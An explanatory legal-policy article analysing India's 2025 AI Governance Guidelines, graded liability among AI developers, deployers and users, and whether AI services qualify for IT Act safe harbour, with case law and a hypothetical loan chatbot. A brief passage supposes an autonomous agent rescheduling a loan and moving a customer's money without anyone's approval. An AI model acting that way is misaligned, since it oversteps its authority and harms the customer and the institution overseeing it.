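# Graded liability and accountability for AI in India's AI Governance Guidelines

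## What are the guidelines, and which Indian laws already assign responsibility for AI harm?

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* are a policy document written by a committee and released by India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) on 5 November 2025. They advise the country on how to encourage the use of artificial intelligence while limiting its harm, covering topics that include computing power, training data, skills, regulation and new public bodies. The guidelines recommend a "graded" system of liability, or legal responsibility, for harm caused by AI. Under this system, responsibility depends on what an actor does, how much risk it could anticipate and how much care it took.

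The guidelines are not legally binding, because Parliament did not enact them and MeitY did not issue them as rules under any statute. The government's announcement, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (Press Information Bureau, 2025), presents them as a "foundational reference" for policymakers, researchers and industry. For example, a company can ignore their advice on transparency reports without breaking the law. However, the committee expects regulators to make some of the voluntary measures mandatory as the industry matures.

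The committee's central choice was to do without an AI act. It surveyed foreign regimes, including the European Union's AI Act and South Korea's framework law, and concluded that "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". It reasoned that existing Indian laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime can address many of the risks if the authorities enforce them promptly. It recommended that regulators in each sector govern the applications of AI, and that targeted amendments fill any gaps a legal review finds. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, described the policy at the launch as "using existing legislation wherever possible". So for now, anyone harmed by an AI system in India depends on statutes that Parliament mostly wrote for other purposes.

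The guidelines took about two years to produce. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, its chief adviser on science. The group formed a subcommittee on AI governance, and MeitY published the subcommittee's draft report for comment in January 2025. Government bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals sent more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 MeitY appointed a drafting committee to review them and write the final version. Its chair was Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras who had also sat on the subcommittee. The other members included MeitY officials, the technology lawyer Rahul Matthan and Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India.

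### Developers, deployers and users

The committee divides the actors in what it calls the AI value chain into developers, deployers and users, but its glossary defines none of these terms. In common usage, a developer builds or trains an AI model or system, a deployer uses that system in its own product, service or decisions, and a user is the person or organisation that operates the deployed system.

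Suppose a company (the developer) trains a language model and sells access to it. A stockbroker (the deployer) builds the model into a chatbot for its clients. A client (the user) asks the chatbot what it costs to leave a fund early, gets a wrong answer and loses money by acting on it. These roles can overlap. A broker that trained its own model would be both developer and deployer, and one that bought a model and trained it further on its own records would fall somewhere between the two. The victim can also be someone other than the user. If someone uses an image generator to fake a neighbour's face, the user is the wrongdoer, and the neighbour who is harmed is not a developer, deployer or user.

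These actors can bear two kinds of responsibility. The guidelines define accountability as the obligation to account for one's actions, accept responsibility and disclose results. Liability is narrower. It is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and the glossary has no entry for it. The broker is accountable if it has to explain what its chatbot did and deal with the client's complaint, but it is liable only if a law allows a court or regulator to make it pay. Indian law already contains accountability duties that give the victim no direct remedy. For example, 2022 directions require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents to the national response team, CERT-In, within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days.

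### What the committee's map of harms covers

Two annexures to the guidelines carry the argument that existing law is enough for now. Annexure 3 is a list of statutes and regulators' rules with a note on how each bears on AI. Annexure 4 matches seven harms to laws:

| Harm | Laws that the committee lists |
|---|---|
| AI-generated sexual video depicting a child | IT Act; criminal code; child sexual offences act of 2012 |
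| Impersonation by deepfake | Criminal code; IT Act |
| Training a model on personal data without consent | Digital Personal Data Protection Act; IT Act |
| Misleading advertisements about an AI service | Consumer Protection Act |
| Use of copyright material in AI output without permission | Copyright Act |
| Market manipulation through algorithmic trading | SEBI Act; Banking Regulation Act; sector guidelines |
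| Discrimination by AI recruitment tools | Acts on disability, transgender persons, wages and caste atrocities |

The committee calls the list illustrative, and it has few entries on the hardest liability questions. No row covers bodily injury or an honest mistake, such as a missed tumour or the broker's wrong answer. Most entries describe deliberate or at least recognisable wrongdoing carried out using AI. The right-hand column lists only the laws, so one has to read each statute to learn whether it applies to the developer, the deployer or the user.

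Under the criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita of 2023, responsibility usually falls on the user. The committee cites the code's offences of cheating by personation, forgery, circulating obscene material and defamation. It also cites section 66D of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act, India's main law on digital services), which covers cheating by personation with a computer. In a deepfake case, the natural defendant is the person who made or spread the fake. The developer of the image generator is less directly involved, and the annexures do not explain when it would also be guilty.

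### Data protection: one answerable party

Under the *Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, a "Data Fiduciary" is anyone who, alone or with others, "determines the purpose and means of processing of personal data", and a "Data Processor" processes data on a fiduciary's behalf. Section 8(1) makes the fiduciary responsible for complying with the Act even when a processor does the work, and no agreement between them can change that.

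In the chatbot example, the rule makes the broker, as deployer, responsible if it sends client records to the developer's servers for processing and the developer leaks them. The National e-Governance Division (NeGD), a government technology body, explains in its guide to the statute, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), that a security failure by the processor counts against the fiduciary, which faces a penalty of up to 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion) and may try to recover it under its contract. If the developer decides for itself to train its next model on those records, it also becomes a fiduciary under the Act's definition, because it is choosing its own purpose for using them.

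Of these duties, the one in section 8(3) comes closest to addressing AI error. It requires a fiduciary to ensure that data is complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to be used in a decision about a person. This covers errors caused by bad data, but not clearly those that a badly built model produces from accurate data.

The Act also does not apply to personal data that people have themselves made public, such as blog posts, and the committee lists the scope of this exemption for AI training among the unsettled questions. Penalties go to the government's Consolidated Fund, not to the person harmed. The main duties are not yet in force and will start in May 2027, eighteen months after the government's notification of 13 November 2025. Until then, the older rule in section 43A of the IT Act matters more to victims. ICMR's *Ethical Guidelines for Application of Artificial Intelligence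 in Biomedical Research and Healthcare* (2023) describes this rule as requiring a company that negligently fails to protect sensitive personal data to compensate the people affected.

### Consumer law, and whether software is a product

The Consumer Protection Act, 2019 has the widest reach of the statutes in the annexures, because a claimant need not show a crime or a misuse of data. A consumer can complain of a deficiency in a service, which includes fault, imperfection or negligence, or bring a product liability action under section 83 against a manufacturer, service provider or seller for harm "on account of a defective product".

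The second route is the one that could extend liability beyond the broker to the developer, but it depends on whether AI counts as a "product". Section 2(33) of the Act defines a product as any article, goods, substance or raw material, "in gaseous, liquid, or solid state", with intrinsic value and made for trade. The definition does not mention software, and a model that runs on a remote server fits it awkwardly. *Addressing Product and Service Liability Concerns in Artificial Intelligence* (Mehrotra and Sharma, 2025) finds that Indian law is unclear on whether AI is a product or a service. According to Mondaq's *Commercial AI Deployments*, a system may be both, depending on what it does and how its supplier markets it, and the classification decides which standard of liability applies.

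Section 85 of the Act makes a "product service provider" liable for faulty or inadequate service, for negligence or withheld information that caused harm, for inadequate instructions or warnings, and for breach of an express warranty. Those grounds would suit a chatbot well. But section 83 requires the harm to come from a defective product, so if a court held that the model was not a product, even section 85 might not apply. The client could then bring only an ordinary complaint of deficient service against whoever provided the service, in this case the broker.

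Ravindran has since written a working paper with Omir Kumar, Sriya Sridhar and Vibhav Mithal. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* tests the premise of his committee's guidelines against this one statute. The four read the Act broadly, as ThePrint's *Who is liable if AI causes you harm?* (2026) reports. Data providers and model developers could count as manufacturers, firms that fine-tune a model as sellers or service providers, and firms that offer services with it as service providers. "Therefore, technically, the Act seems to cover everyone in the AI chain," they write. But they argue that the Act works only when these roles can be distinguished, and that with AI "responsibility is fragmented and overlapping".

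The second difficulty the paper identifies is proof. A consumer must show that the product was defective or the service deficient, and that this caused the harm. Language models produce some false statements because of how they work, so it is unclear whether one wrong answer among thousands of right ones is a defect, or whether the authorities should judge the system's design instead. No Indian court has had to decide this because, according to the paper, no consumer case about AI has reached one yet. The paper attributes this to low public awareness and a shortage of technical skill in the enforcement agencies. Its conclusion that the Act "seems adequate" for consumer-facing systems is therefore based on the Act's text, with no court rulings to support it.

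General law also applies alongside these statutes. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners, points to negligence for unsafe systems and to contract for disputes over a system's accuracy and performance. The broker would try to recover its loss from the developer under their contract, and the amount would depend on the terms it managed to negotiate.

### Sector rules that put the burden on the deployer

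The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) assigned responsibility for the use of AI in securities markets nine months before the guidelines appeared. Since 2019 it had required brokers, exchanges and mutual funds to report their use of AI, so it knew that they relied on AI for executing orders, surveillance and customer chatbots. *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*, a memorandum to SEBI's board, argued that formally assigning responsibility would make firms take more care in deploying such tools and would protect investors.

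The rule followed in February 2025. SEBI's *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* (2025) inserted regulation 16C, which makes a regulated firm that uses AI "solely responsible" for the security of investors' data, the output it relies on, and compliance with the law. This applies whether the firm built the tool or bought it, and however large or small a part the tool plays in the business. The law firm Fox Mandal notes parallel amendments for stock exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories.

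Regulation 16C is the clearest assignment of responsibility for AI in Indian law, and it is not graded. The broker answers to SEBI for the chatbot's mistake even if the flaw lay wholly in the developer's model and the broker had tested it carefully. An investor at least knows whom to pursue. But while SEBI may take action against the broker, the regulation itself gives the client no right to compensation and imposes no duty on a developer outside SEBI's authority.

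For medical AI, official guidance from the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), the country's main body for biomedical research, tries to divide responsibility by the cause of the failure. If a malfunction stems mainly from flaws in the tool's functionality, the designer, developer or manufacturer may be responsible. If the harm comes from defective implementation, the end-user or the organisation is responsible. ICMR wants the parties to allocate legal responsibility before the tool is used, and it expects health professionals who rely on the tool to be accountable for using it properly.

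The scheme is sensible, but it is ethical guidance rather than a statute, and many failures will have both causes. For example, a developer might train an AI model to read X-rays using data from patients at a few city hospitals, and a rural clinic might install it without the local testing that ICMR advises. The model then misses a case of tuberculosis because the developer's data was too narrow and the clinic's checks were too weak. ICMR calls for a mechanism to identify the "relative roles of stakeholders" in such damage, but gives no method for weighing them.

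### One harm, several actors

The rest of the law has the same difficulty. Each rule applies to a kind of conduct, such as deceiving someone, deciding how to process personal data, providing a poor service, or running a regulated business. The broker's client may have a claim against the broker, SEBI may discipline the broker, and the broker may sue the developer if their contract allows it. These would be separate proceedings under separate tests, and none would require anyone to decide how much of the loss each party should bear.

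Ravindran and his co-authors mention a foreign verdict that did divide responsibility between companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child, and held Meta 70 per cent responsible for the harm and Google 30 per cent. The two companies ran rival platforms and were not part of one supply chain, and American product law differs from India's. Still, the jurors had to decide each company's share, and none of the Indian statutes and sector rules described here contains a formula for doing so. In a February 2026 explainer, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government acknowledged "insufficient clarity on how liability should be attributed" across developers, deployers and end-users.

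## How would graded liability divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users?

The committee addresses this uncertainty in little more than a sentence. In section 2.5 of the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, it favours a "graded liability system" in which an actor's responsibility depends on the function it performed, the level of risk anticipated, and how much due diligence it undertook. The committee gives no weights for these factors and no worked example. It then lists remaining work, such as clarifying how existing law governs each actor and recommending principles for attributing liability.

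The guidelines create no new penalties or offences, as Mondaq's *Marking the Beginning India's First Step Towards AI Regulation* points out. The law firm JSA (2025) overstates the guidelines by saying they require organisations to adopt graded liability. A company cannot adopt a liability system for itself, because legislatures and courts decide who must pay.

### Function, risk and diligence

If responsibility depends on function, it is based on the work an actor does, whatever its label. This suits actors with several roles. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, pointed out that a single government body can supply the data for an AI system, build it, deploy it and use it. But considering function does not determine which function matters most. Training a language model takes far more work than connecting it to a company's price list, yet a mistake in the connection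 may be what misleads the customer.

The second factor, risk, is ambiguous because of the word "anticipated". It could mean what the actor actually foresaw, but then a company that never tested its product would bear little liability because it anticipated little. Negligence law usually avoids this problem by asking what a reasonable person would have foreseen, and a sensible drafter would do the same. Risk could also mean a category that a regulator sets in advance. The committee wants India to develop its own risk classification but has not written one.

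The guidelines word the diligence requirement differently in three places. The executive summary bases liability on "whether due diligence was observed", which suggests a yes-or-no test. The accountability principle in Part 1 refers to "due diligence conditions imposed", so somebody must first impose the conditions. Section 2.5 refers to "the degree to which due diligence is undertaken", which suggests a scale. The Press Information Bureau repeated the Part 1 wording in February 2026.

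These differences would affect how much a victim receives. Suppose an AI error costs someone 100,000 rupees, and the deployer would ordinarily owe all of it. If diligence is a full defence, a careful deployer pays nothing. If diligence only reduces liability, a careful deployer might pay 40,000. If diligence is a separate duty, the deployer pays 100,000 either way, plus a penalty if it was careless.

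When a full defence removes a party's liability or a reduction lowers it, someone else must bear the remaining loss, and this may be the victim if the developer was also careful. The committee accepts that AI can cause harm "despite reasonable precautions", but it does not explain who should pay then.

There is also no general standard for measuring diligence. EY's *AI governance guidelines* praises India for not making due diligence mandatory, unlike the European Union. That spares companies some work now, but it would leave a court to decide, after the harm, how much testing was enough. The committee's lists of next steps omit diligence and tie each actor's obligations only to function and risk.

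### Duties that do not compensate anyone

The committee's examples of obligations are transparency reporting, audits, content removal, grievance redressal and legal assistance. These are accountability duties, and whether a company performs them does not necessarily determine whether it owes compensation under another law.

The committee does not divide these duties neatly by role:

- **Developers and deployers** should both publish transparency reports on the risk of harm in India, and share sensitive reports confidentially with regulators. Both should also set up a way for people to report AI-related harm.
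- **Deployers** receive the most detailed instructions on grievances. Their complaint channels should be visible, work in several languages and formats, and respond within a reasonable time. People should be able to complain without fear of retaliation, and companies should use the complaints to improve their products.
- **Users** have no specific duty of their own. The committee includes them in the AI value chain and wants the law to clarify their position, but its accountability principle mentions only developers and deployers.

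The text does not assign audits, content removal or legal assistance to any particular role. Content removal would naturally fall to whoever hosts the material. "Legal assistance" presumably means helping the authorities with investigations, though the committee does not explain the term.

The guidelines contain no standard of care for users. This omission matters because the term covers both the maker of a fraudulent deepfake, who can anticipate the harm, and a person who follows a chatbot's bad advice.

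To encourage companies to perform their duties, the committee proposes several checks that rely on reputation and outside scrutiny. Under self-certification, a company has auditors or standards bodies validate its results. Under peer monitoring, competitors and civil society groups watch for violations and report them. Third parties could also audit systems, and regulators and parliamentary committees could question companies about their voluntary efforts. The committee also wants a master circular, a single document listing the regulations that apply to AI, which would help deployers find the relevant laws but would not fill gaps in them.

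These checks are voluntary, but one of the committee's recommendations is to "mandate grievance redressal mechanisms". Elsewhere it treats such mechanisms as a basic voluntary commitment for low-risk systems. The two positions are consistent if they describe stages, with complaint channels starting as voluntary and regulators later making them compulsory.

### Tolerance for a first error

In Section 2.5, the committee also notes a recommendation that financial regulators take a "tolerant" stance towards "first time/one-off aberrations". It does not adopt the idea for every sector, and it adds that the rule of law is paramount.

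The recommendation comes from the *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), written by a committee that the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, appointed to study AI in finance. Four of its eight members, including Ravindran and Matthan, also served on MeitY's drafting committee. The report's version of graded liability is clearer than the MeitY committee's, and much more favourable to customers than the quoted words suggest.

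The bank committee would hold a bank fully responsible for compensating its customers' losses and grade only the supervisor's response to the bank. To qualify for leniency, the bank should have followed safeguards such as incident reporting, root-cause analysis, independent audits and regular red teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). The supervisor should then give it a reasonable chance to correct a first failure before taking full action. Leniency ends if the bank repeats the breach, fails to fix a known problem or is grossly negligent.

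India's AI Governance Guidelines mention the tolerance for first errors but leave out the duty to compensate. Someone who read only the guidelines could easily conclude that the victim of a first error should expect less compensation.

The argument for leniency is that AI outputs are probabilistic, so even a careful bank will have some failures. The bank committee warns that if every failure brings a penalty, developers may restrict their systems so heavily that the systems lose much of their value. Fear of punishment also gives a bank a reason to hide its mistakes. MeitY's committee applies similar reasoning to its proposed national database of AI incidents, which it wants organisations to report to without the threat of penalties.

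The injured person, however, is harmed just as much when the error is the bank's first. A single flaw can also mislead thousands of customers before anyone notices, and the bank committee does not specify whether that counts as one aberration or thousands. If ten banks buy the same faulty chatbot, each might claim the error as its first. Full compensation answers much of this objection, but only for people who discover the mistake and pursue it. When individual losses are small, a supervisor's penalty may be the only real pressure on the bank.

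The same committee recommends lighter compliance for AI systems that make small loans, for example under 100,000 rupees, to bring first-time borrowers into the banking system. It would keep basic safeguards against discrimination and predatory lending. However, these borrowers may be the least likely to challenge the output of a bank's AI system.

### What changed from the January 2025 draft

The subcommittee's draft covered more actors than the final text does. Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) lists five groups: the people the data describes, data providers, developers, deployers and end-users. Developers included model builders, and deployers included app builders and distributors. The subcommittee thought looking at all these actors together could clarify how to divide responsibility and liability among them.

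The subcommittee suggested giving each actor a permanent digital identity, so that records of their activities could establish "liability chains". Such records might show that a vendor changed a chatbot's instructions the day before the chatbot misled someone, but not whether the vendor had been careless or how much of the loss the vendor should pay.

The final text keeps the value chain, the voluntary commitments and the general idea of building legal requirements into technology. It drops the liability chains and usually names only developers, deployers and users. Neither Mondaq's summary nor the contemporary review by Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, mentions a three-factor formula in the draft, so the formula appears to be the drafting committee's main addition. Omitting data providers could matter. If a company sells unrepresentative medical scans to a developer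 and the resulting model misses a disease, the final text does not clearly cover the seller.

Sridhar, a legal academic, criticised the draft, arguing that voluntary commitments create no effective obligations towards citizens and rely on the goodwill of technology companies. This criticism still applies to the final version. The drafting committee would reply that existing laws still bind those companies and that it wants regulators to enforce them promptly. That reply is fair where a law clearly covers the harm but weak where the law is uncertain, as it is on whether software is a product.

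The Centre for Internet & Society objected that an approach confined to responsibilities and liabilities was too narrow, and asked for rights and means of redress as well. The final text partly meets this request with detailed advice on complaint channels. But these channels do not give people a right to a remedy, and the committee does not set a deadline for a response or provide for an appeal.

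### An illustration: the misleading loan chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a bank offers its borrowers a chatbot that a software vendor built on another company's language model. A customer who has lost her job asks in Tamil whether she can skip two loan instalments. The chatbot tells her she can do so free of charge. The bank then charges her 20,000 rupees in penalties and reports the missed payments to a credit bureau.

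An investigation finds that the vendor had loaded the terms of a different loan, that the model tended to give confident answers when it lacked information, and that the bank had tested the chatbot only in English. The three factors apply as follows:

| Actor | Function | Risk it could anticipate | Due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company (developer) | Trained a general-purpose model | False answers in general, but not this one | Published warnings; did little testing in Tamil |
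| Vendor (developer of the chatbot) | Connected the model to the loan terms | Wrong advice to borrowers | Failed to check the documents |
| Bank (deployer) | Offered the chatbot and charged the penalties | Wrong advice to borrowers, many of whom speak Tamil | Tested in English only |
| Customer (user) | Asked a question and relied on the answer | Little | Did not check her loan agreement |

The formula allows different results. One judge could reasonably assign half of the loss (10,000 rupees) to the bank, 40 per cent (8,000 rupees) to the vendor and 10 per cent (2,000 rupees) to the model company. Another could make the bank pay everything, because it alone dealt with the customer and charged the penalties. A third could reduce the customer's award because she did not read the agreement.

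The Reserve Bank's committee would reach a simpler result. It suggests treating customer-facing chatbots as medium-risk and systems that decide on loans as high-risk, but in both cases the bank would owe the customer her full loss. The bank should also have told her that she was dealing with AI and let her switch to a human. But money alone would not repair her credit record, so a working complaint channel might help her as much as a damages claim.

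### What the formula leaves unanswered

Suppose the vendor has gone bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, the customer loses the vendor's 8,000 rupees. Under joint and several liability, she could collect the whole 20,000 from the bank, which would bear the risk of the vendor's bankruptcy. The word "proportional" in section 2.5 suggests separate shares, but the committee never says which rule it intends. Menon, Deshmukh and Bharuka (2026), in *Reforming India's AI Liability Regime*, note that Indian contract and tort law allow joint liability, and that courts have applied it to sellers and manufacturers in consumer cases. They found no structured way of allocating responsibility among the actors behind an AI system in the statutes they reviewed.

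The customer would also need evidence. She may have a copy of the conversation, but the companies hold the test results and the system's logs. If she has to prove that they lacked diligence, she could lose a good case because she cannot get those records. Menon and colleagues point to the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, under which a court can order a manufacturer to disclose technical evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses without justification. They recommend that India adopt disclosure rules and presumptions of causation, neither of which the guidelines propose.

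Contracts could undo any division of liability the law makes. The vendor might cap its liability to the bank at one year's fees, and the bank's terms might tell customers not to rely on the chatbot. Data protection law prevents a company from using a contract to avoid its statutory responsibility for personal data, but the committee suggests no similar limit for graded liability.

The formula is also hard to apply to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If the vendor had used one, the model's developer might have had no contract with the vendor or the bank, might not have known about the chatbot and might have been unable to withdraw the model. The developer's function would have ended at release, which suggests a small share of responsibility, but it may also have been the actor best able to improve the model's Tamil before then.

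Autonomous agents raise the opposite problem, because the system itself takes the harmful step. If the chatbot were an agent, for example, it could reschedule the loan and move the customer's money without anyone's approval. MeitY's committee says agents may require a new approach to governance and recommends human oversight at critical decision points, but section 2.5 contains no rule on liability for agents' actions. The Reserve Bank's committee would keep banks liable for the actions of any autonomous system they deploy.

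### Support for the proposal, and a rival test

Law firms and consultants have mostly welcomed the direction of the guidelines. Khaitan & Co's note on the *India AI Governance Guidelines* gives the example of a wrong diagnosis for which the developer, the hospital or the physician might be liable. The firm considers current law not fully equipped for such cases and supports the committee's call for clarity. But that call does not specify what testing is enough, or who pays if all three have done it.

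Menon and colleagues favour a control test, which would assign responsibility according to each actor's influence over the system. This resembles the function factor but is more specific, because it focuses on who was best placed to prevent the harm. In the chatbot case, the vendor controlled the documents, and the bank controlled the launch and the penalties. The idea would not be new to Indian law, since the Consumer Protection Act already treats "substantial control" over a product's design, testing or manufacture as one ground for holding a seller liable.

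Menon and colleagues also suggest that India study a California bill, SB 813, which would give developers a defence against some civil claims if an approved independent body had certified their systems. A company could then establish its diligence before any harm occurred, but a victim's claim would depend partly on how good the certifier was. They do not present control as a complete solution, and they acknowledge that even mature legal systems have not settled how to divide liability among several AI actors.

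## Can an AI service claim safe harbour under the IT Act?

An AI service that composes its own answers probably cannot claim safe harbour for them, but no Indian court has given a final ruling. Safe harbour is the conditional immunity that section 79 of the IT Act gives intermediaries, which are services that handle other people's electronic records. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*, Parliament added this exemption in 2008, and intermediaries include internet providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social media sites. If the exemption protected the companies behind the loan chatbot from the customer's claim, they would not have to argue about their shares of her loss.

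### The statutory test

The test combines the definition of an intermediary in section 2(1)(w) with the conditions in section 79, which Indian Kanoon's *Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000) reproduces in full. A court would ask five questions:

1. Is the service an intermediary for this record? It is if it receives, stores or transmits the record on behalf of another person, or provides a service with respect to it. The definition applies to each "particular" record, so a company can be an intermediary for a user's post but not for its own press release.
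2. Is the content a third party's? Section 79(1) protects an intermediary only for third-party information, data or links.
3. Was the service's role limited enough? It qualifies if it only provides access to a system over which third parties' information is transmitted or temporarily stored or hosted. Otherwise, it must not initiate the transmission, select the receiver, or select or modify the information.
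4. Did it observe due diligence? The IT Rules, 2021 set out most of what this involves, such as telling users what they may not post and handling complaints.
5. Has it forfeited the immunity under section 79(3)? It has if it conspired in, aided or induced the unlawful act. It also has if it received "actual knowledge" or a government notice of unlawful material and did not remove it promptly. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, as Governance Now's *Safe harbour under siege after AI content rules* explains, the Supreme Court held that actual knowledge means a court or government order, so a user's complaint is not enough.

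A service that passes the test is protected even if other laws would make it liable, because section 79 overrides them. But a service that fails is not automatically liable. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells people that a caterer poisoned the guests at a wedding. Without safe harbour, the chatbot's provider can face a defamation claim, but the caterer still has to prove it. If the chatbot merely leaves the caterer out of a list of recommendations, the caterer may have no claim under any law, in which case the provider does not need safe harbour.

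### The committee's position

The committee discusses this test in section 2.3 of the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. It observes that the definition of an intermediary is broad enough to include cyber cafes, but that it is unclear how the definition applies to systems that generate data from prompts or even autonomously. It tentatively concludes that many AI systems fall outside the immunity because they create or alter content themselves. It wants Parliament to amend the IT Act to clarify how to classify AI systems, what their obligations are and how liability may arise.

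The committee also calls for further deliberation on the liability of developers and deployers who fail to observe due diligence under the IT Act, without first establishing whether they are intermediaries. Under section 79, an intermediary must observe due diligence to keep its immunity, so a developer that is not an intermediary has no immunity to lose. Under the committee's graded liability, more diligence could mean a smaller share of responsibility, whereas an intermediary that breaches its due diligence duties can lose its whole immunity for the content in question.

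### Active and passive intermediaries

Indian courts have disagreed about how much a platform can do before it loses protection. In *Christian Louboutin v. Nakul Bajaj* (2018), a case about a website that sold luxury shoes, the Delhi High Court distinguished passive platforms from those that actively take part in sales. It also held that carelessness about intellectual property could amount to aiding or inducing the unlawful act, as Bhatt & Joshi Associates' *Section 79 Safe Harbour and AI Platforms* recounts. The law firm thinks this approach applies fully to generative AI, where the central question would be whether producing text or video counts as selecting or modifying information.

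Two other Delhi rulings favour platforms. In *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016), the court accepted that automatically reformatting users' uploads and adding advertisements need not count as modifying their content under section 79. In *Amazon v. Amway* (2020), a two-judge bench rejected the distinction between active and passive intermediaries because section 79 does not contain it.

An AI company could cite the MySpace and Amazon rulings to argue that an automated and elaborate service can still be an intermediary. However, third parties supplied the songs on MySpace and the product listings on Amazon. A language model composes new sentences, so its provider first has to show that those sentences are a third party's information.

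### Applying the test to four services

A platform that hosts AI images its users made elsewhere can most easily claim safe harbour, because it stores them on the users' behalf, just as it would photographs. DSK Legal's *From Neutral Conduits to Content Architects* distinguishes this from a platform offering its own AI. The best argument against safe harbour is that the platform selects information by choosing which images to promote. The Amway ruling makes that argument harder to sustain, and the platform should usually keep safe harbour if it observes due diligence and obeys removal orders.

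#### A standalone chatbot

The only Indian ruling on whether a chatbot is an intermediary came from the Calcutta High Court on 20 May 2026. IndiaMART, an online marketplace for businesses, had sued OpenAI. Sourav reports in *ChatGPT Is 'Originator', Not 'Intermediary' Under IT Act* that IndiaMART alleged ChatGPT deliberately excluded its site from search results while linking to its rivals. IndiaMART asked for an interim order, which Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur refused.

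The judge took the provisional view that ChatGPT is an "originator", the Act's term for someone who sends or generates an electronic message, or has one sent or generated. According to BananaIP, he reasoned that traditional search engines crawl, rank and display existing material, while ChatGPT synthesises responses and creates new electronic records, at least in part. The classification matters because the Act's definition of an originator excludes intermediaries. ThePrint reports that X Corp, which runs the social network X, relied on the same distinction in a dispute over posts by the journalist Rana Ayyub, arguing that Ayyub was liable for them as their originator and the platform was not.

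OpenAI's best reply is that the user is the originator. Bar and Bench's *Generative AI* reports that the judge acknowledged that ChatGPT produces nothing until someone types a prompt. The user therefore "causes" the message to exist, and OpenAI provides a service with respect to it. This argument is persuasive when the user supplies the substance, such as by asking the chatbot to translate an insulting letter. It is much weaker when the user asks an innocent question about a caterer and the model supplies the false accusation. In the loan example, the bank's case would be weaker still, because it used the chatbot to advise its own customers about its own loans.

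The ruling is weaker authority than headlines suggest. The judge called the question of whether ChatGPT is an intermediary "complicated and vexed" and left it for a trial with technical and expert evidence, as SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India's IT Act?* notes. The classification also did not affect the result, because even if ChatGPT were an intermediary, IndiaMART still had to show that OpenAI had breached some other legal right, and it could not. The court found, at least provisionally, that there is no legal right to visibility on a private AI platform, according to JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026). The judge added that the law predates generative AI and that legislation may be necessary, Court Book reports. The main suit continues.

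#### An image generator built into a social network

X offers its users Grok, a chatbot that can also produce images. On 2 January 2026 MeitY sent X a notice about people using Grok to make and share obscene images of women. The ministry accused X of failing in its due diligence and warned that the company could lose safe harbour, according to LiveLaw. It gave X 72 hours to report what action it had taken and demanded an audit of how Grok processes prompts and generates images, according to Tech Policy Press. X removed the content and deleted 600 accounts, according to Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* (2026).

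X can argue that it is an intermediary for whatever its users post, including pictures they made with Grok, and that the wrongdoer is the person who typed the prompt. Against this, Supreme Court Observer points out that the platform controls the model's configuration, training data and filters, all of which shape the image. Bhatia reports in Campaign India that officials and legal experts think X could be seen as enabling harmful content rather than merely hosting it.

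A court might reasonably treat hosting and generating content as separate activities. X would then have a fair claim to immunity for hosting a user's post, but a weak one for generating the image, and a weaker one still if Grok published the image directly as a reply. The notice did not resolve this. Chambers considers it unclear whether Grok's output counts as third-party content, and no court had to decide because X complied.

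MeitY could act quickly because X is a social media intermediary with duties under the IT Rules. Tech Policy Press warns that existing regulation may not clearly cover the same harm on a standalone chatbot.

#### A search engine's AI summary

Section 2(1)(w) names search engines as intermediaries, so a search company starts with a better claim to safe harbour than a chatbot company. It can argue that an AI summary only condenses and links to other people's pages, but condensing a page means selecting and modifying its information. The Calcutta court distinguished ranking from synthesis, and under that distinction an AI summary is synthesis, like ChatGPT's output.

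Safe harbour for an AI search summary could depend largely on the source of the error. If a newspaper falsely reports that a doctor has lost her licence and the summary accurately repeats the report with a link, the company can at least point to a third party's statement. If the summary confuses her with another doctor of the same name, no third party made the claim. The ordinary links below the summary should keep their protection in either case.

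### The February 2026 rules on synthetic content

MeitY amended the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February, to deal with deepfakes (Nishith Desai Associates, 2026). The amendment applies to "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material created or altered by computer that depicts a person or event in a way viewers are likely to take for real. It excludes pure text, so the loan chatbot's written advice is outside the amendment's duties.

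An intermediary whose service lets people create or share synthetic material must take reasonable technical measures against prohibited kinds, including child abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, forged documents and deceptive depictions of real people or events. It must prominently label all other synthetic material and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies the tool used to make it. Large social media platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer.

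The amendment also cut the time an intermediary has to obey a removal order from 36 hours to 3, and the time it has to act on a person's complaint about sexual images of themselves from 24 hours to 2.

These duties are part of due diligence, so an intermediary that breaches them can lose its safe harbour. MeitY explains in its FAQ, *IT (Intermediary Guidelines & Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, that a large platform which knowingly permits or fails to act on unlawful synthetic content is deemed to have failed in due diligence. It also says that removing content with automated tools under the rules will not count against intermediaries under section 79(2).

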